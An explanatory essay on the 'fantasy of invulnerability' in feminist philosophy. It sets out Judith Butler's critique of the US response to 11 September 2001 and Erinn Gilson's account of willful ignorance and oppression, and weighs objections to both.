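# The fantasy of invulnerability and its link to domination

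## What do theorists mean by vulnerability and by a fantasy of invulnerability?

The fantasy of invulnerability, an idea from feminist philosophy and political theory, is a false picture people have of themselves or their nation as beyond harm, and it shapes what they do. The best-known arguments about it come from two American philosophers. Judith Butler, already known for their work on gender, took up the subject after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and accused the United States of responding by denying its own vulnerability. Erinn Gilson applied Butler's idea to everyday life. She argues that pursuing invulnerability keeps people ignorant of their own vulnerability, and that this ignorance supports other kinds of ignorance that help oppression last.

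Both philosophers give ordinary words an unusual sense, beginning with vulnerability itself.

### Harm or openness

"Vulnerability" comes from the Latin *vulnus*, a wound, and in everyday English a vulnerable person is someone who is easy to hurt. Officials and charities call adults or households vulnerable when they are more likely than most to come to harm and therefore ought to be looked after. Beauchemin's master's thesis on Gilson and Butler, *Repenser le rapport à la vulnérabilité* (2021), collects philosophers' objections to this usage. They argue that it treats vulnerability as a built-in trait of certain groups, which invites condescension, and that it implies everyone else, through luck or merit, is not vulnerable at all.

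Gilson's main objection to the usual definition of vulnerability is that it is wholly negative, according to Hekman's (2014) review of Gilson's book *The Ethics of Vulnerability* (2014). If vulnerability were only exposure to pain, the right response would always be to reduce it, and people who prize invulnerability would be right to do so. Gilson thinks this attitude is harmful because someone who regards vulnerability as weakness will not attend to her own and will respond badly to other people's.

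Gilson instead defines vulnerability as openness to being affected. In *Toward a Pluralist Approach to Vulnerability* (2024), she gives the example of minor surgery. The patient is vulnerable to the knife and also in having to trust strangers with her body while she is unconscious, and that second kind of vulnerability is how she gets better. Gilson also gives the example of empathy, which a person could not feel if nothing could affect her.

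Butler (2009) takes much the same view in *Frames of War*, arguing that a vulnerable body can be injured, but that pleasure and hope also depend on its contact with a world it does not control. The philosopher Pamela Sue Anderson similarly argued in a keynote address at Women in Parenthesis' *International Women's Day Conference* (2016) that people have reduced vulnerability to an openness to violence and left out the openness to affection.

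Some theorists define vulnerability more narrowly. Gilson's review essay *Thinking Through Vulnerability* discusses the philosopher Estelle Ferrarese, for whom vulnerability is exposure to a harmful event that also breaks a moral expectation. On that definition, calling oneself vulnerable already makes a demand on somebody. Straehle's *Vulnerability, Autonomy and the Limits of Epistemology* describes another approach, which treats vulnerability as a limit on autonomy. On this view, a vulnerable person cannot freely decide the course of her life because she depends on what someone else does. Narrow definitions like these help to identify who is owed something, which a word that applies to every human being cannot do by itself.

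The definition of vulnerability affects whether someone who denies being vulnerable is wrong. Suppose a rich and healthy man says he is not vulnerable. He may well be right if the word means "more exposed than most", but he is wrong if it means "capable of coming to harm", and that is enough for a critic to accuse him of denial. The argument about violence could therefore rely on harm alone, provided that everyone is liable to it, and Butler often switches to the word "injurability" when discussing war. The broad definition adds that the man could not shut out every injury without also shutting out love and learning.

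### A shared condition and unequal risks

Philosophers of vulnerability distinguish an ontological kind from a situational kind so that they can call everyone vulnerable and still say that a refugee is in more danger than a professor. Ontological vulnerability comes from what we are, beings who have bodies, depend on others and die. Beauchemin describes it as universal, constant (nobody grows out of it) and ambiguous, since the same condition makes both abuse and love possible. Situational vulnerability is the added exposure that comes from circumstances such as poverty or war. Carla Bagnoli, in *Vulnerability and the Incompleteness of Practical Reason*, makes a similar distinction between "constitutive" and "circumstantial" vulnerability.

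Gilson's examples show that everyone is vulnerable, but not equally. A mother worries about what wildfire smoke will do to her child, then realises that the air she calls bad would make a good day for her sister on the West Coast. A girl who came to the United States from Guatemala without her parents packs cereal on the night shift and struggles to stay awake at school. Everyone needs clean air and sleep, but money, geography and immigration status strongly affect who gets too little of them.

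Butler draws a closely related distinction between *precariousness* and *precarity*. Precariousness is the shared condition. Any life can end by accident or by somebody's decision, and it lasts only while other people and institutions support it. An infant survives because someone feeds it, and in Butler's view adults never wholly leave that position, since a life is always in some sense "in the hands of the other". Precarity is the unequal form that politics gives to this condition. Butler uses the word for populations whose networks of support are failing, and who therefore face more hunger, disease, displacement and violence than others do. Butler does not always keep to these definitions. Early in the book's introduction, Butler writes of "the precarity of life" where the later wording would call for precariousness, and elsewhere describes precariousness itself as unequally distributed.

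These terms also only partly match the other vocabulary. A mountaineer on a dangerous ridge is situationally vulnerable, but this isn't precarity, because no government put her there. According to Hekman, Gilson considers precariousness narrower than vulnerability. Butler would resist describing the bare human body first and adding the politics afterwards, because on their account a body depends on social arrangements from birth.

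### Three drivers

"Invulnerability" can refer to a fact, a norm or a delusion. Three drivers illustrate these in turn. Anna's heavy car has airbags, a reinforced cabin and automatic brakes, and she would walk away from most collisions. Ben admires racing drivers and hates to look nervous at the wheel, but he knows that crashes kill and wears a seat belt. Carl doesn't wear one because he believes nothing could happen to him.

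Anna has some *actual invulnerability*, meaning that she really is hard to hurt, at least on the road. This invulnerability is a matter of degree and covers only some dangers. Her heart could still fail while she is driving, and she depends on other people for fuel, roads and repairs. Butler remarks in *Frames of War* that no amount of will or wealth can rule out illness and accident, although people use both to keep up the illusion that they can.

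Ben accepts the *ideal of invulnerability*, a social norm according to which it is admirable to be, or seem, impossible to hurt and in need of no one. He learned it from films and from other men. It can make him ashamed of flinching without giving him any false beliefs about cars.

Carl has the *fantasy of invulnerability*. His picture of himself as beyond harm is false, and it guides what he does.

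One person may combine all three, but they need not go together. Anna may have no illusions, and Carl drives an old car with bad brakes. But protection can plausibly lead to illusion. Beauchemin describes invulnerability in social life as a status that gives some people the power to hide the vulnerability they still have. A man with a cook, a cleaner and a private doctor may come to think he needs nobody, even though he relies on these people every week.

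It is still reasonable to seek protection. Gilson (2018), in *Beyond Bounded Selves and Places*, looks for an idea of security that does not equate it with invulnerability. People wear seat belts, for example, because they accept that they might crash. Butler, too, asks for a world that protects vulnerable bodies without trying to abolish their vulnerability.

Not every feeling of invulnerability is like Carl's. In work on young adolescents reported by the University of Illinois, the psychologist Patrick Hill measured two such feelings separately. Adolescents who scored high on "danger invulnerability", the sense that physical risks do not apply to them, also reported more delinquency, drug use and depressive symptoms. Those who scored high on "psychological invulnerability", the sense that they are not easily hurt emotionally, were better adjusted and coped better. These are correlations,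 and Hill was not studying domination, but they are a reason not to treat psychological invulnerability as a symptom of a problem.

### Disavowal and fantasy

Carl knows that he could be hurt in a car crash. He pays for insurance, slows down when he passes a wreck, and straps his daughter into her seat, yet he drives off without fastening his own belt. Psychoanalysts call this *disavowal*. Freud used the term (in German, *Verleugnung*) for the refusal to accept something that a person has perceived. Someone who disavows a fact knows it at one level but acts as if he did not. Disavowal differs from lying, which is meant to deceive someone else, and from ignorance, in which the person doesn't know the fact at all.

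Both the feminist and the psychoanalytic strands of the argument depend on the notion of disavowal. Gilson is interested in what she calls "willful ignorance", which people keep up, often unconsciously, because it serves them. In a passage that Beauchemin quotes, she describes it as "closer to a disavowal than a dismissal". Anderson likewise held that people are ignorant of vulnerability because they disavow their knowledge of it, not because they lack that knowledge.

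The notion of disavowal is useful but easy to abuse. A critic who accuses someone of it has to show both that the person knows something and that the person refuses to accept it. In Carl's case, the daughter's belt is evidence that he knows, and his own belt is evidence that he refuses to accept it. A critic who shows only one of these can make any reply fit the accusation, treating a man's claim that he is safe as denial and his admission that he will die as lip service.

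*Fantasy* also has a technical sense in psychoanalysis, where it means an imagined scene, often unconscious, in which a wish comes true. In ordinary speech, a fantasy is a daydream, and the dreamer knows it is one. But a person can arrange perceptions and actions around a fantasy in the psychoanalytic sense for years without ever putting it into words. Carl would never agree with the sentence "I cannot die", but his fantasy shows in what he does with his hands when he gets into the car.

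The exact phrase varies from author to author. In *Violence, Mourning, Politics*, Butler writes of a "fantasy of mastery", which may be institutionalised. A state can therefore base its budgets, war plans and speeches on the assumption that it is untouchable, even if no minister believes this. Butler grants that nations are not psyches and warns against diagnosing them with the disorders of individuals, but still describes both as "subjects", meaning models of how an agent acts. Gilson writes chiefly of an ideal of invulnerability. People can hold an ideal openly, as Ben does, whereas a fantasy works only as long as the person who has it doesn't examine it too closely.

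### Mastery, sovereignty and domination

*Mastery*, in this literature, is the aim of complete control over oneself, other people and events. It has little to do with a pianist's mastery of the keyboard, or with the feeling of competence that Hill's adolescents reported. Butler's best illustration of its limits is grief. People can't decide how they will go through a loss, work at it and finish on schedule. They may start the day with a plan, then have to abandon it when a wave of grief hits them.

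In law and politics, *sovereignty* means supreme authority within a territory. In *Precarious Life*, Butler (2004) interprets present-day national sovereignty as an attempt to overcome a vulnerability to injury that no state can get rid of, and in *Frames of War* they describe a "sovereign subject", a person or state that pretends others cannot affect it. Butler's use of the term differs from the legal one, since a small country with a modest army can be sovereign in law without imagining that it is safe from its neighbours.

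*Domination* is a lasting relation in which one party controls or uses another who cannot effectively resist. Violence can be over in a second and need not involve domination, as when a stranger punches a man in a bar and runs off. Domination can also exist without violence. An owner who never hits his slave still dominates him, because he could hit him at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. Butler describes a political version, in which people face arbitrary violence from a state and can turn only to that same state for protection. When domination falls on whole groups and runs through a society's institutions and habits, philosophers usually call it *oppression*, the word Gilson prefers.

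People often use violence to establish or maintain domination, but evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other. For example, a finding that people who feel invulnerable get into more fights would not show that they go on to dominate others.

### The thesis

The thesis is that people and states that disavow their own vulnerability and picture themselves as invulnerable are drawn towards mastery over others to keep that picture intact. On this view, they are therefore more likely to commit violence and to create or uphold lasting domination.

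Butler gave an early version of *Violence, Mourning, Politics* as a lecture in New York in December 2001, published it as an article in 2003, and reprinted it in *Precarious Life* in 2004. The article deals with war, and its central claim is only that denying vulnerability "can fuel" the instruments of war. In her article *Vulnerability, Ignorance, and Oppression* (2011) and her 2014 book, Gilson argues that the ideal of invulnerability produces ignorance, and that oppression rests on this ignorance.

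Neither philosopher says how often any of this happens, so the two sentences above put the claims more firmly than either of them does. Beauchemin, who is sympathetic to both, describes the claims he examines as philosophical hypotheses and suggests that social psychologists might test them.

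## What did Judith Butler say the United States was denying after 11 September 2001?

Al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Within a month American aircraft were bombing Afghanistan, whose Taliban rulers had sheltered the group, and in March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq. Butler gave the first version of *Violence, Mourning, Politics* two months into the Afghan war. They condemned the attacks and rejected the idea that America had deserved them. But Butler was troubled by how quickly the country turned to war, and blamed this partly on the country's refusal to accept that Americans depend on other people and can be hurt by them.

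### What grief reveals

The essay begins with bereavement and later turns to foreign policy. Freud at first thought that mourners recover by moving their attachment from the dead person to someone new. He later changed his mind, and Butler agrees that one person cannot simply replace another. For Butler, people mourn when they accept that a loss will change them, possibly forever, without knowing how.

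Butler thinks our ties to others "compose us", so losing a person changes who we are in a way that losing a car does not. Suppose a woman's husband dies after forty years of marriage. She was the one who worried while he joked, and half her opinions took shape in arguments with him. Without him she doesn't quite know who she is. She was this dependent on him all along, but she had little reason to notice it while he was alive.

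Butler finds the same dependence in sexual desire and in infancy, and describes violence as an exploitation of it. Butler still leaves room for independence. Movements for women's and gay rights have to claim that people's bodies are their own, and Butler says they should do so without embarrassment. But in Butler's view, people who think of themselves only as independent have forgotten that they became who they are by depending on others.

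This argument is more persuasive about husbands and parents than about strangers. A critic could agree that the widow's marriage made her who she is and still doubt that a farmer in Afghanistan had any part in that. The attacks proved that strangers can kill, and it is hard to see how a country could prevent such attacks without help from abroad, but neither fact shows that strangers make us who we are. In the preface to *Precarious Life*, Butler makes a more modest claim, that our lives depend on people we will never know. Butler admits there to not knowing how to theorise this interdependence, but the political argument needs only the modest claim.

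### A border that others could cross

Most Americans lost no relative in the attacks, but according to Butler they lost their "First Worldism", the belief that their country could cross other countries' borders while nobody could cross its own. The belief had some basis in history. In his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2001), given nine days after the attacks, George W. Bush reminded his audience that for 136 years Americans had fought their wars on foreign soil, "except for one Sunday in 1941".

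Butler thought that some good could come of losing this belief. Someone who has just learned how it feels to fear an attack from the sky might ask who else lives with that fear, and why some people live with so much more of it. Butler saw little of this questioning, and describes instead a rush to close the borders and a new suspicion of anyone who looked vaguely Arab, including Sikhs and Hindus. Officials warned people to be on guard without saying against what, so everyone could imagine their own enemy.

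Butler connects this reaction with a fear of grief. They say Bush announced that the country had finished grieving and that resolute action should now replace grief. Action appeals to people who are afraid to grieve because it seems to offer a way back to the world as it was, or as they like to remember it. Mourners have to accept that they will change, whereas a government that promises victory can suggest that only the enemy needs to change. Butler says that denying vulnerability through "an institutionalized fantasy of mastery" can feed war.

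The United States then reasserted its sovereignty just when its weakness had become obvious. Butler notes that it needed international support but insisted on leading. It claimed to treat its prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, a naval base in Cuba, consistently with the Geneva Convention, yet decided for itself what the convention required. It also announced that it was time for Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, to go. Butler concludes that the country was trying to restore its "imagined wholeness" by denying "its own vulnerability, its dependency, its exposure", while exploiting the same features in others. This made weakness look like something only other people had. In Butler's view, one effect was that American newspapers mourned the dead of 11 September at length and hardly mentioned the Afghans whom American bombs had killed.

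### Protection without invulnerability

Butler writes that people who suddenly find themselves vulnerable can try to look impermeable and become violent themselves, or they can go numb, as if they were already dead and had nothing more to fear. Butler prefers a world in which bodily vulnerability is "protected without therefore being eradicated".

A government that took this advice could still screen luggage, share intelligence with its neighbours and put murderers on trial without believing that it would one day be safe from everyone. In *Frames of War*, Butler recommends protection through international agreements that start from the fact that every country is exposed to the others. In *Judith Butler on Rethinking Vulnerability, Violence, Resistance* (2020), Butler wrote that they did not oppose "vulnerability papers" that would let more migrants cross borders.

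Butler gives no test for telling when protection becomes an attempt to eradicate vulnerability. Bombing a terrorist training camp could be either, so an official who fully agreed with the essay would still not know whether to approve it.

### The speech and the strategy

Butler's charge about grief rests largely on Bush's speech to Congress. Butler dates the speech to 21 September, probably because their note cites a newspaper, but Bush gave it on the evening of the 20th. In another essay in the book, Butler writes that he called for "an end to grief", in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the official text. Bush said, "Our grief has turned to anger and anger to resolution." Near the end he remarked that "even grief recedes with time and grace", then held up a dead police officer's badge, given to him by the man's mother, and promised not to forget. He never declared that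 the mourning was over, but Butler was right that he described grief as having already become a reason to act.

A more serious objection is that the government publicly stressed American vulnerability, sometimes in language close to Butler's. Bush told Congress, "We are not immune from attack." A year later, the White House set out its foreign and military policy in *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002). It described the vulnerability of the country's open way of life to terrorism as "a new condition of life" that would last long after those responsible for the attacks had been punished. The *National Strategy for Homeland Security* similarly told Americans to accept some risk of terrorism "as a permanent condition".

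The government also acknowledged that it could not manage alone. Bush said that the United States would need help from foreign police forces, intelligence services and banks. In his letter introducing the *National Security Strategy*, he wrote that no nation could build a safer world by itself.

Butler's defenders can reply that a person may proclaim an injury and still deny what it implies about his relations with others. A man whose house has been burgled might show his neighbours the broken window and ask them to keep watch, then tell them that he will search their houses whenever he thinks it necessary and that they may never search his. He admits that burglars can get in and that he needs help, but he won't accept that his neighbours are also vulnerable to him, or that this gives them any right to restrain him.

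Much of the *National Security Strategy* fits this description. The administration promised to seek allies but reserved the right to act alone, and to strike first even when it did not know where or when an enemy would attack. It wanted forces strong enough to deter any rival from trying to match American power. It also rejected any jurisdiction over Americans by the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes. In the speech, Bush called his demands on the Taliban "not open to negotiation or discussion" and told every nation to choose between America and the terrorists.

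The documents therefore support a narrower charge than the one Butler made. The government admitted that others could hurt the country and that it needed their help, but it refused to be answerable to them. That refusal may not involve denial, since the government may have known exactly how exposed the country was and simply been strong enough to get its way. Powerful states have often preferred rules that bind other states but not themselves.

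Bush's claims about the future are the best evidence in the speech for a fantasy of mastery. He said that nobody could know the course of the conflict, "yet its outcome is certain", and that America would define its times and not be defined by them. The *National Security Strategy* opens its chapter on terrorism with his earlier statement that the country had a responsibility to "rid the world of evil", which no army could do. Still, leaders say such things in many wars to calm frightened people, and it is hard to know how literally Bush meant them.

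Butler did notice the proclamations of injury. In the preface, Butler says that some public mourning is prolonged and ritualised, and that it can justify an endless war by repeatedly presenting the nation as a victim. This makes the charge about grief harder to test, because if both hurried and prolonged mourning show denial, a government could hardly mourn in a way that would disprove the charge.

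Bush's speech partly supports Butler if the test is whether the mourners came to care about other people's exposure to harm as well as their own. Bush honoured the citizens of 80 other nations who had died in the attacks. He also described Afghans as hungry and brutalised, and said women were barred from school. But he blamed all this suffering on the Taliban and did not mention the Afghans whom an American war might kill. Butler makes a related complaint about the administration's sudden interest in Afghan women, recalling the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak's phrase about white men "saving brown women from brown men".

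### Whose denial?

Butler extends an argument about personal grief to the state. Schippers (2019) notes that Butler objects in the same terms to shoring up the borders of a body and those of a nation. Cousens, in *Corporeal Vulnerability and the Temporality of Feminist Theory*, likewise takes Butler to mean that bodily vulnerability underlies the existence of nations as well as psyches. However, a nation has no body and does not grieve as a person does.

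Butler tries to avoid this difficulty by treating a "subject" as a model of how to act, not as a mind. Butler argues that when officials act in America's name, they also establish what it means to act as an American. A citizen can learn this role, as a recruit learns to be a good soldier, without having any particular neurosis. This is a sensible way to talk about a nation, but Butler doesn't stick to it, or to their own warning against diagnosing nations as if they were patients. In the same essay Butler writes of "infinite paranoia", "racial hysteria" and "narcissistic" fantasies, and in the preface they diagnose a national melancholia.

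Some of the argument works without the analogy, because states depend on each other in ways that have nothing to do with psychology. In the *National Security Strategy*, for example, the administration said that American forces would need bases in other countries and temporary access to more.

The motive is harder to transfer from a person to a state. A bereaved man might throw himself into a project or a fight to avoid the pain of grief. A state feels nothing, so if pain drove the United States to war, it was the pain of a president, his advisers, journalists and voters. That is quite possible. The historian Melvyn Leffler, whose work Stieb (2023) discusses in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, stresses how strongly the attacks affected top officials, who visited the ruins of the World Trade Center and met the bereaved. But we then need to know which people could not bear to grieve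 and whether they were the people who wanted war, and Butler doesn't try to find out.

### Ordinary reasons for war

The invasion of Afghanistan can be explained without Butler's account. Al-Qaeda had trained there, and Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and close the camps. When the Taliban refused, the United States attacked to prevent further terrorism and to warn other governments against sheltering terrorists. A government with no illusions about its own safety could have made the same decision. Butler's account may better explain how Americans thought of the Afghan dead than why the war began.

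Iraq is a harder case because it had no part in the attacks. Stieb divides scholars of the invasion into two schools. Scholars in the security school, including Leffler and the political scientist Robert Jervis, think Bush and his advisers sincerely feared that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might help terrorists. Bush and his advisers were wrong about the weapons, but so were most analysts, even in countries that opposed the war. Scholars in the hegemony school think the administration used this threat as a pretext for preserving American dominance, a goal several senior officials had favoured for years. Security scholars reply that the attacks were the new factor in 2001, since the United States was already powerful and ambitious.

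The security school's account is almost the reverse of Butler's. According to Stieb, its members argue that officials went to war because they felt extraordinarily vulnerable after the attacks and would no longer tolerate risks they had previously lived with. The *National Security Strategy* similarly argued that the threat of retaliation would not deter terrorists who wanted to die, so the United States might have to strike before a threat was fully formed.

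Butler could answer that fear and denial go together. In *Frames of War*, Butler describes a politics "driven by horror at the thought of the nation's destructibility", in which the horror makes people try not to think about it. A policy of removing threats before they form does look more like an attempt to eradicate vulnerability than an attempt to protect people who have to live with it. But an official who overestimates a danger is exaggerating his vulnerability. To call this denial, Butler would have to show that he was also trying to escape a fact he could not accept, and a mistaken intelligence report doesn't show that.

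Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, offers an explanation closer to Butler's, calling the invasion a "performative war". Butt argues that a dominant state wants nobody to challenge it, and that the United States needed to demonstrate its strength because al-Qaeda had challenged it publicly. Both writers treat the war as a kind of display, but a display meant to deter enemies is different from one meant to reassure the nation itself. A government that knows it is vulnerable has every reason to look invulnerable, so if Butt is right, perhaps nobody in Washington believed that the United States was invulnerable.

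Historians may never be able to settle this from the records. Stieb points out that they have seen only a fraction of the documents and disagree about how far to trust officials' accounts of their own motives. People are also unlikely to record something they disavow.

Butler's account is more plausible as an explanation of why the public accepted the wars. In the preface, Butler argues that a war can have popular consent only if people come to see it as "good and right and true". Officials might have invaded Iraq out of fear or ambition, while many voters supported them because victory promised to restore the safe country they remembered. Surveys of Americans after the attacks can provide some evidence about the voters. This reading also fits Butler's modest wording, since something can fuel a war without having started it.

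### Moving the injury elsewhere

Butler wrote the essays in *Frames of War* between 2004 and 2008, after the world had seen photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq. Butler now describes a more active denial, in which a nation tries to present itself as "radically invulnerable to attack", with the help of media that make its violence look righteous and its destruction unthinkable. Its citizens defend their own border but cross other people's without hesitation. Butler had said in 2004 that the United States exploited other people's vulnerability, and *Frames of War* explains what the country gains by doing so.

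The "sovereign subject" cannot get rid of its capacity to be injured, but according to Butler it can try to shift this capacity onto someone else. It injures another, then treats the injury as proof that the other is vulnerable by nature, which makes the subject itself seem invulnerable by contrast. In some of the photographs from Abu Ghraib, for example, smiling guards stand beside naked, hooded prisoners. The guards were just as mortal as the prisoners, but viewers are unlikely to think of that when they first see the pictures.

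Butler first says that creating this appearance becomes "one aim" of violence. A few lines later, they say the "primary purpose" of violence is to secure an impossible effect of mastery. The first claim is plausible, at least for torture and for bombing that is meant to be seen. The second is much stronger, and Butler gives no evidence that soldiers or generals typically use force mainly to feel invulnerable.

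The American reaction to the photographs also complicates the account. If the abuse made Americans look invulnerable, we might expect those who cared most about the nation's image to welcome the pictures, but they wanted them hidden. Butler quotes the television host Bill O'Reilly, who refused to broadcast them, and thinks that people like him wanted to stop the public from feeling outrage. But the reason O'Reilly gave was that the pictures would stir up hatred of America and that "more people are going to get killed", so he knew that Americans could be hurt, whatever else he was denying.

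In *Good Grief*, a review of *Frames of War*, Williams objects that Butler treats American military policy as if it rested on "an ontological mistake", when nobody really denies that Iraqis have lives. He is criticising Butler's claim that Americans regard some deaths as impossible to grieve, but a similar objection applies to the fantasy of invulnerability. An air force general sends drones because he knows that his pilots can die. If the fantasy exists, it is more likely among people who watch the war on television than among those who plan it.

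*Frames of War* contains a better answer to the objection that the government had proclaimed its vulnerability all along. Butler distinguishes between seeing injury as something that can happen to anyone and making it part of a people's identity, so that they are victims "by definition". People who see themselves as victims by definition can talk constantly about their wounds and still feel entitled to wound others. Butler therefore wants governments to recognise that their enemies' citizens are as easy to hurt as their own. Butler admits that this recognition might not make anyone less violent, since seeing how easily people could be hurt can also make someone want to hurt them.

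## How does Erinn Gilson explain the pursuit of invulnerability?

Butler wrote mostly about governments and wars, but Gilson looks for the same denial of vulnerability in ordinary life, where she thinks people learn it. In a passage Beauchemin quotes from Gilson's 2014 book, she agrees that war and terrorism deserve attention but argues that "the mundane, the minor and the everyday" deserve just as much, since graver abuses build on them.

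Gilson takes much of her starting point from Butler. She agrees that social norms affect whose vulnerability people notice, and that people deny their own vulnerability to protect their idea of who they are. She also defends Butler's account of why vulnerability can lead to violence. In her review essay *Ann Murphy, Violence and the Philosophical Imaginary* (2013), she argues that people dislike feeling vulnerable so much that they do all they can to avoid feeling that way again, and so react too quickly and too defensively.

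According to Hekman, Gilson finds Butler too abstract about how people live with vulnerability in practice. Butler's concept of precariousness is also too narrow for Gilson's purpose because it concerns threats to life, and a man who can't bear to be contradicted in a meeting seldom fears for his life.

Gilson asks why people who can see that everyone falls ill, grows old and needs help behave as if this did not apply to them. In *Vulnerability, Ignorance, and Oppression*, she answers that pursuing invulnerability closes them off from other people and from new knowledge. Habits and norms produce most of this ignorance, without anyone having to choose it.

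### A manager who is never in doubt

David manages a team that prepares bids for a construction company. He never admits in a meeting that he doesn't know something, and he comes to work even when he has a fever. After David's father had a stroke, his doctor recommended a heart check-up, which David has cancelled twice. Ten days before a deadline, Elena, who works out the costs, catches pneumonia. The bid goes in late and the company loses the contract. David tells his director that Elena planned badly and should have finished her figures early enough to allow for a setback.

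According to Beauchemin, Gilson thinks people like David learn to behave this way because they soon discover the advantages of looking invulnerable. Others take them more seriously and promote them sooner if they sound certain, hide their feelings, compete hard and state their opinions forcefully. In time they come to think that being invulnerable is the same as being competent. Perhaps David once said, as a junior, that he wasn't sure of a figure, and the next project went to a colleague who sounded sure and was wrong. After a few years of this, he no longer notices that he is hiding anything.

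Citing the theorist Sara Ahmed, Beauchemin corrects one detail by pointing out that powerful people display plenty of emotion, and that anger or disgust can make someone look strong. David, for example, would lose face by crying about his father but not by shouting at a supplier.

These rewards explain why people act invulnerable better than why they believe they are. David would get the same promotions if he sounded confident at work and quietly saw his cardiologist. So the rewards account more easily for someone like Ben, the driver who hates to look nervous but wears his seat belt, than for Carl, who thinks nothing could happen to him. Perhaps a person who keeps hiding his doubts eventually finds it easier not to have them. Gilson's notion of willful ignorance is meant to describe how this happens.

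### Ignorance that people keep up

The notion comes from the epistemology of ignorance, which studies how people produce and maintain ignorance. The political philosopher Charles Mills started the field in the 1990s with his work on racism. Beauchemin illustrates its main idea with two things most Canadians don't know. The number of planets in the Milky Way is hard to find out, whereas they could easily look up the history of slavery in Canada but might prefer not to know it.

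Tuana (2006), in *The Speculum of Ignorance*, drew up a list of kinds of ignorance from the history of the women's health movement, whose members recovered and created knowledge about women's bodies. Beauchemin sets out four kinds, and David could be an example of each:

- People may know that they are ignorant and not care. David has no idea how pneumonia spreads and has never wanted to find out.
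- They may not realise that they are ignorant, because their interests or their established beliefs hide the gap. David assumes that only old people get pneumonia, so it doesn't occur to him to check.
- They may be ignorant because people in authority want them to be. The company keeps its figures on sick leave from its managers.
- They may be willfully ignorant, which means that they don't know they are ignorant and don't want to know. David changes the subject whenever a colleague mentions a hospital, and would sincerely deny that he does so.

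Gilson thinks that most people's ignorance of their own vulnerability is willful ignorance, which Tuana describes as a "systematic process of self-deception" (quoted in Beauchemin). In her 2015 chapter *Intersubjective vulnerability, ignorance, and sexual violence*, Gilson calls this ignorance "an unconscious but active interest in denying vulnerability" (quoted in Beauchemin). She says that it protects people from being affected by what happens to others, and so from having to change their beliefs.

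David's behaviour meets the test for disavowal. He keeps cancelling the check-up, even though he has bought insurance against losing his income through illness. Without the policy, his cancellations might only mean that he had never thought about his heart.

Gilson compares willful ignorance with *bad faith*, a term the existentialist philosophers Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir used for lying to oneself about an uncomfortable fact of one's existence. They were mainly interested in people who deny their freedom, but Gilson applies the idea to vulnerability. She thinks people find its mixture of good and bad hard to bear, so they get rid of the discomfort by treating vulnerability as wholly bad and then deciding that they don't have it.

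Beauchemin thinks the comparison adds little, and notes that both Tuana and Gilson say it needs more work. But it does suggest a second motive for ignoring vulnerability, which is fear. If David ignores his vulnerability only because this helps his career, he should be able to face it on holiday, when no one from work is watching. If it frightens him, he will avoid the cardiologist then too. The two motives call for different remedies, because many employees could still be frightened after a company stopped rewarding bluster.

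### Can unconscious ignorance be willful?

Beauchemin admires Gilson's work but has two objections to her use of "willful ignorance". The first concerns the word "willful", which normally means deliberate or even stubborn. Gilson insists that this ignorance is unconscious and that society encourages it, so it is unclear what part a person's will plays in it.

One way to answer him is to look at the small things David does, such as cancelling an appointment because he is busy or changing the subject because hospitals are gloomy. He does each on purpose and could give a reason for it, but he never notices that they add up to a policy. This would also make it easier to say what he is responsible for, because he did pick up the phone and cancel, whereas it seems harsh to blame him for an unconscious process.

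"Motivated" may be a better word than "willful" for the ignorance Gilson describes, because a motive can affect what people notice without their deciding anything. Woomer (2015), in *A Unified Account of Motivated Ignorance*, defines motivated ignorance as a lack of knowledge that a person cultivates or maintains to serve their desires, interests, needs or goals. But philosophers often use the two terms interchangeably, and neither explains how a person manages to avoid knowledge without realising it.

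Beauchemin also doubts that Gilson can apply Mills and Tuana's concept of ignorance to ignorance of oneself without changing it. Mills and Tuana were describing people who ignore the oppression of others and their own part in it, which protects one group's advantages and harms another group. For example, a white Canadian who knows nothing about slavery keeps a good opinion of his country, but his ignorance harms other people. David, by contrast, may die of a heart attack because of his own ignorance.

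Gilson has a partial reply, because she says only that the ignorance *appears* to serve the person's interests. David's ignorance may help his reputation while ruining his health. Another difference, though, strengthens Beauchemin's objection. A person can avoid history books for a lifetime, but David feels his body's limits when he gets out of breath on the stairs. To stay ignorant of them he has to keep explaining away what he feels, and "disavowal" seems a better name for that than "ignorance". Beauchemin concludes that Gilson's account of the process is unfinished, and looks for a better one in the psychologist Carol Gilligan's work on dissociation.

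### Treating people as parts

Two of Gilson's notions, willful ignorance and bad faith, describe what goes on in someone who denies being vulnerable. Beauchemin points out that the other two, reductionism and the master subject, describe the social conditions that encourage this denial.

Gilson takes the term *reductionism* from the Indian ecofeminist Vandana Shiva, who uses it for the habit of splitting a complex whole into separate parts that people can manipulate and price. Shiva traces the habit to modern Western science and argues that it caught on because it suited capitalism. Someone who sees a forest as tonnes of timber need not think about the river it protects or the people who live in it. Gilson adds that this way of thinking hides how much we depend on others and on our surroundings.

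In David's project plan, Elena appears as 120 hours of cost estimating. The plan doesn't show that the company never replaced her assistant, or that she had been working weekends since the spring. When those hours aren't delivered, the only cause David can find in the plan is Elena.

Gilson also counts the separation of mind from body as a kind of reductionism. People who see the body as an object for the mind to control can imagine that a strong enough will would free them from bodily needs. David seems to think something like this when he comes to work with a fever. Gilson sees the same wish in the pressure to meet extreme standards of health, strength and youth.

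Beauchemin likes the idea but finds it imprecise. Shiva never says exactly what makes a way of thinking reductionist, and she condemns Western science as a whole, although science has also shown how closely living things depend on one another. The check-up that David avoids is a product of modern medicine, and it would tell him more about his vulnerability than anything else he could do. There is nothing wrong with a simplified plan, since every plan leaves things out, but David is wrong to keep relying on his when he has good reason to look beyond it.

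### The master who needs a servant

The *master subject* comes from the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood's book *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993). As Beauchemin explains it, Plumwood's master depends in two ways on the people he treats as inferior. He needs their work to live, and he needs them to be beneath him, because otherwise he would not be a master. Admitting this dependence would damage his picture of himself as superior and self-sufficient, so he has to deny it.

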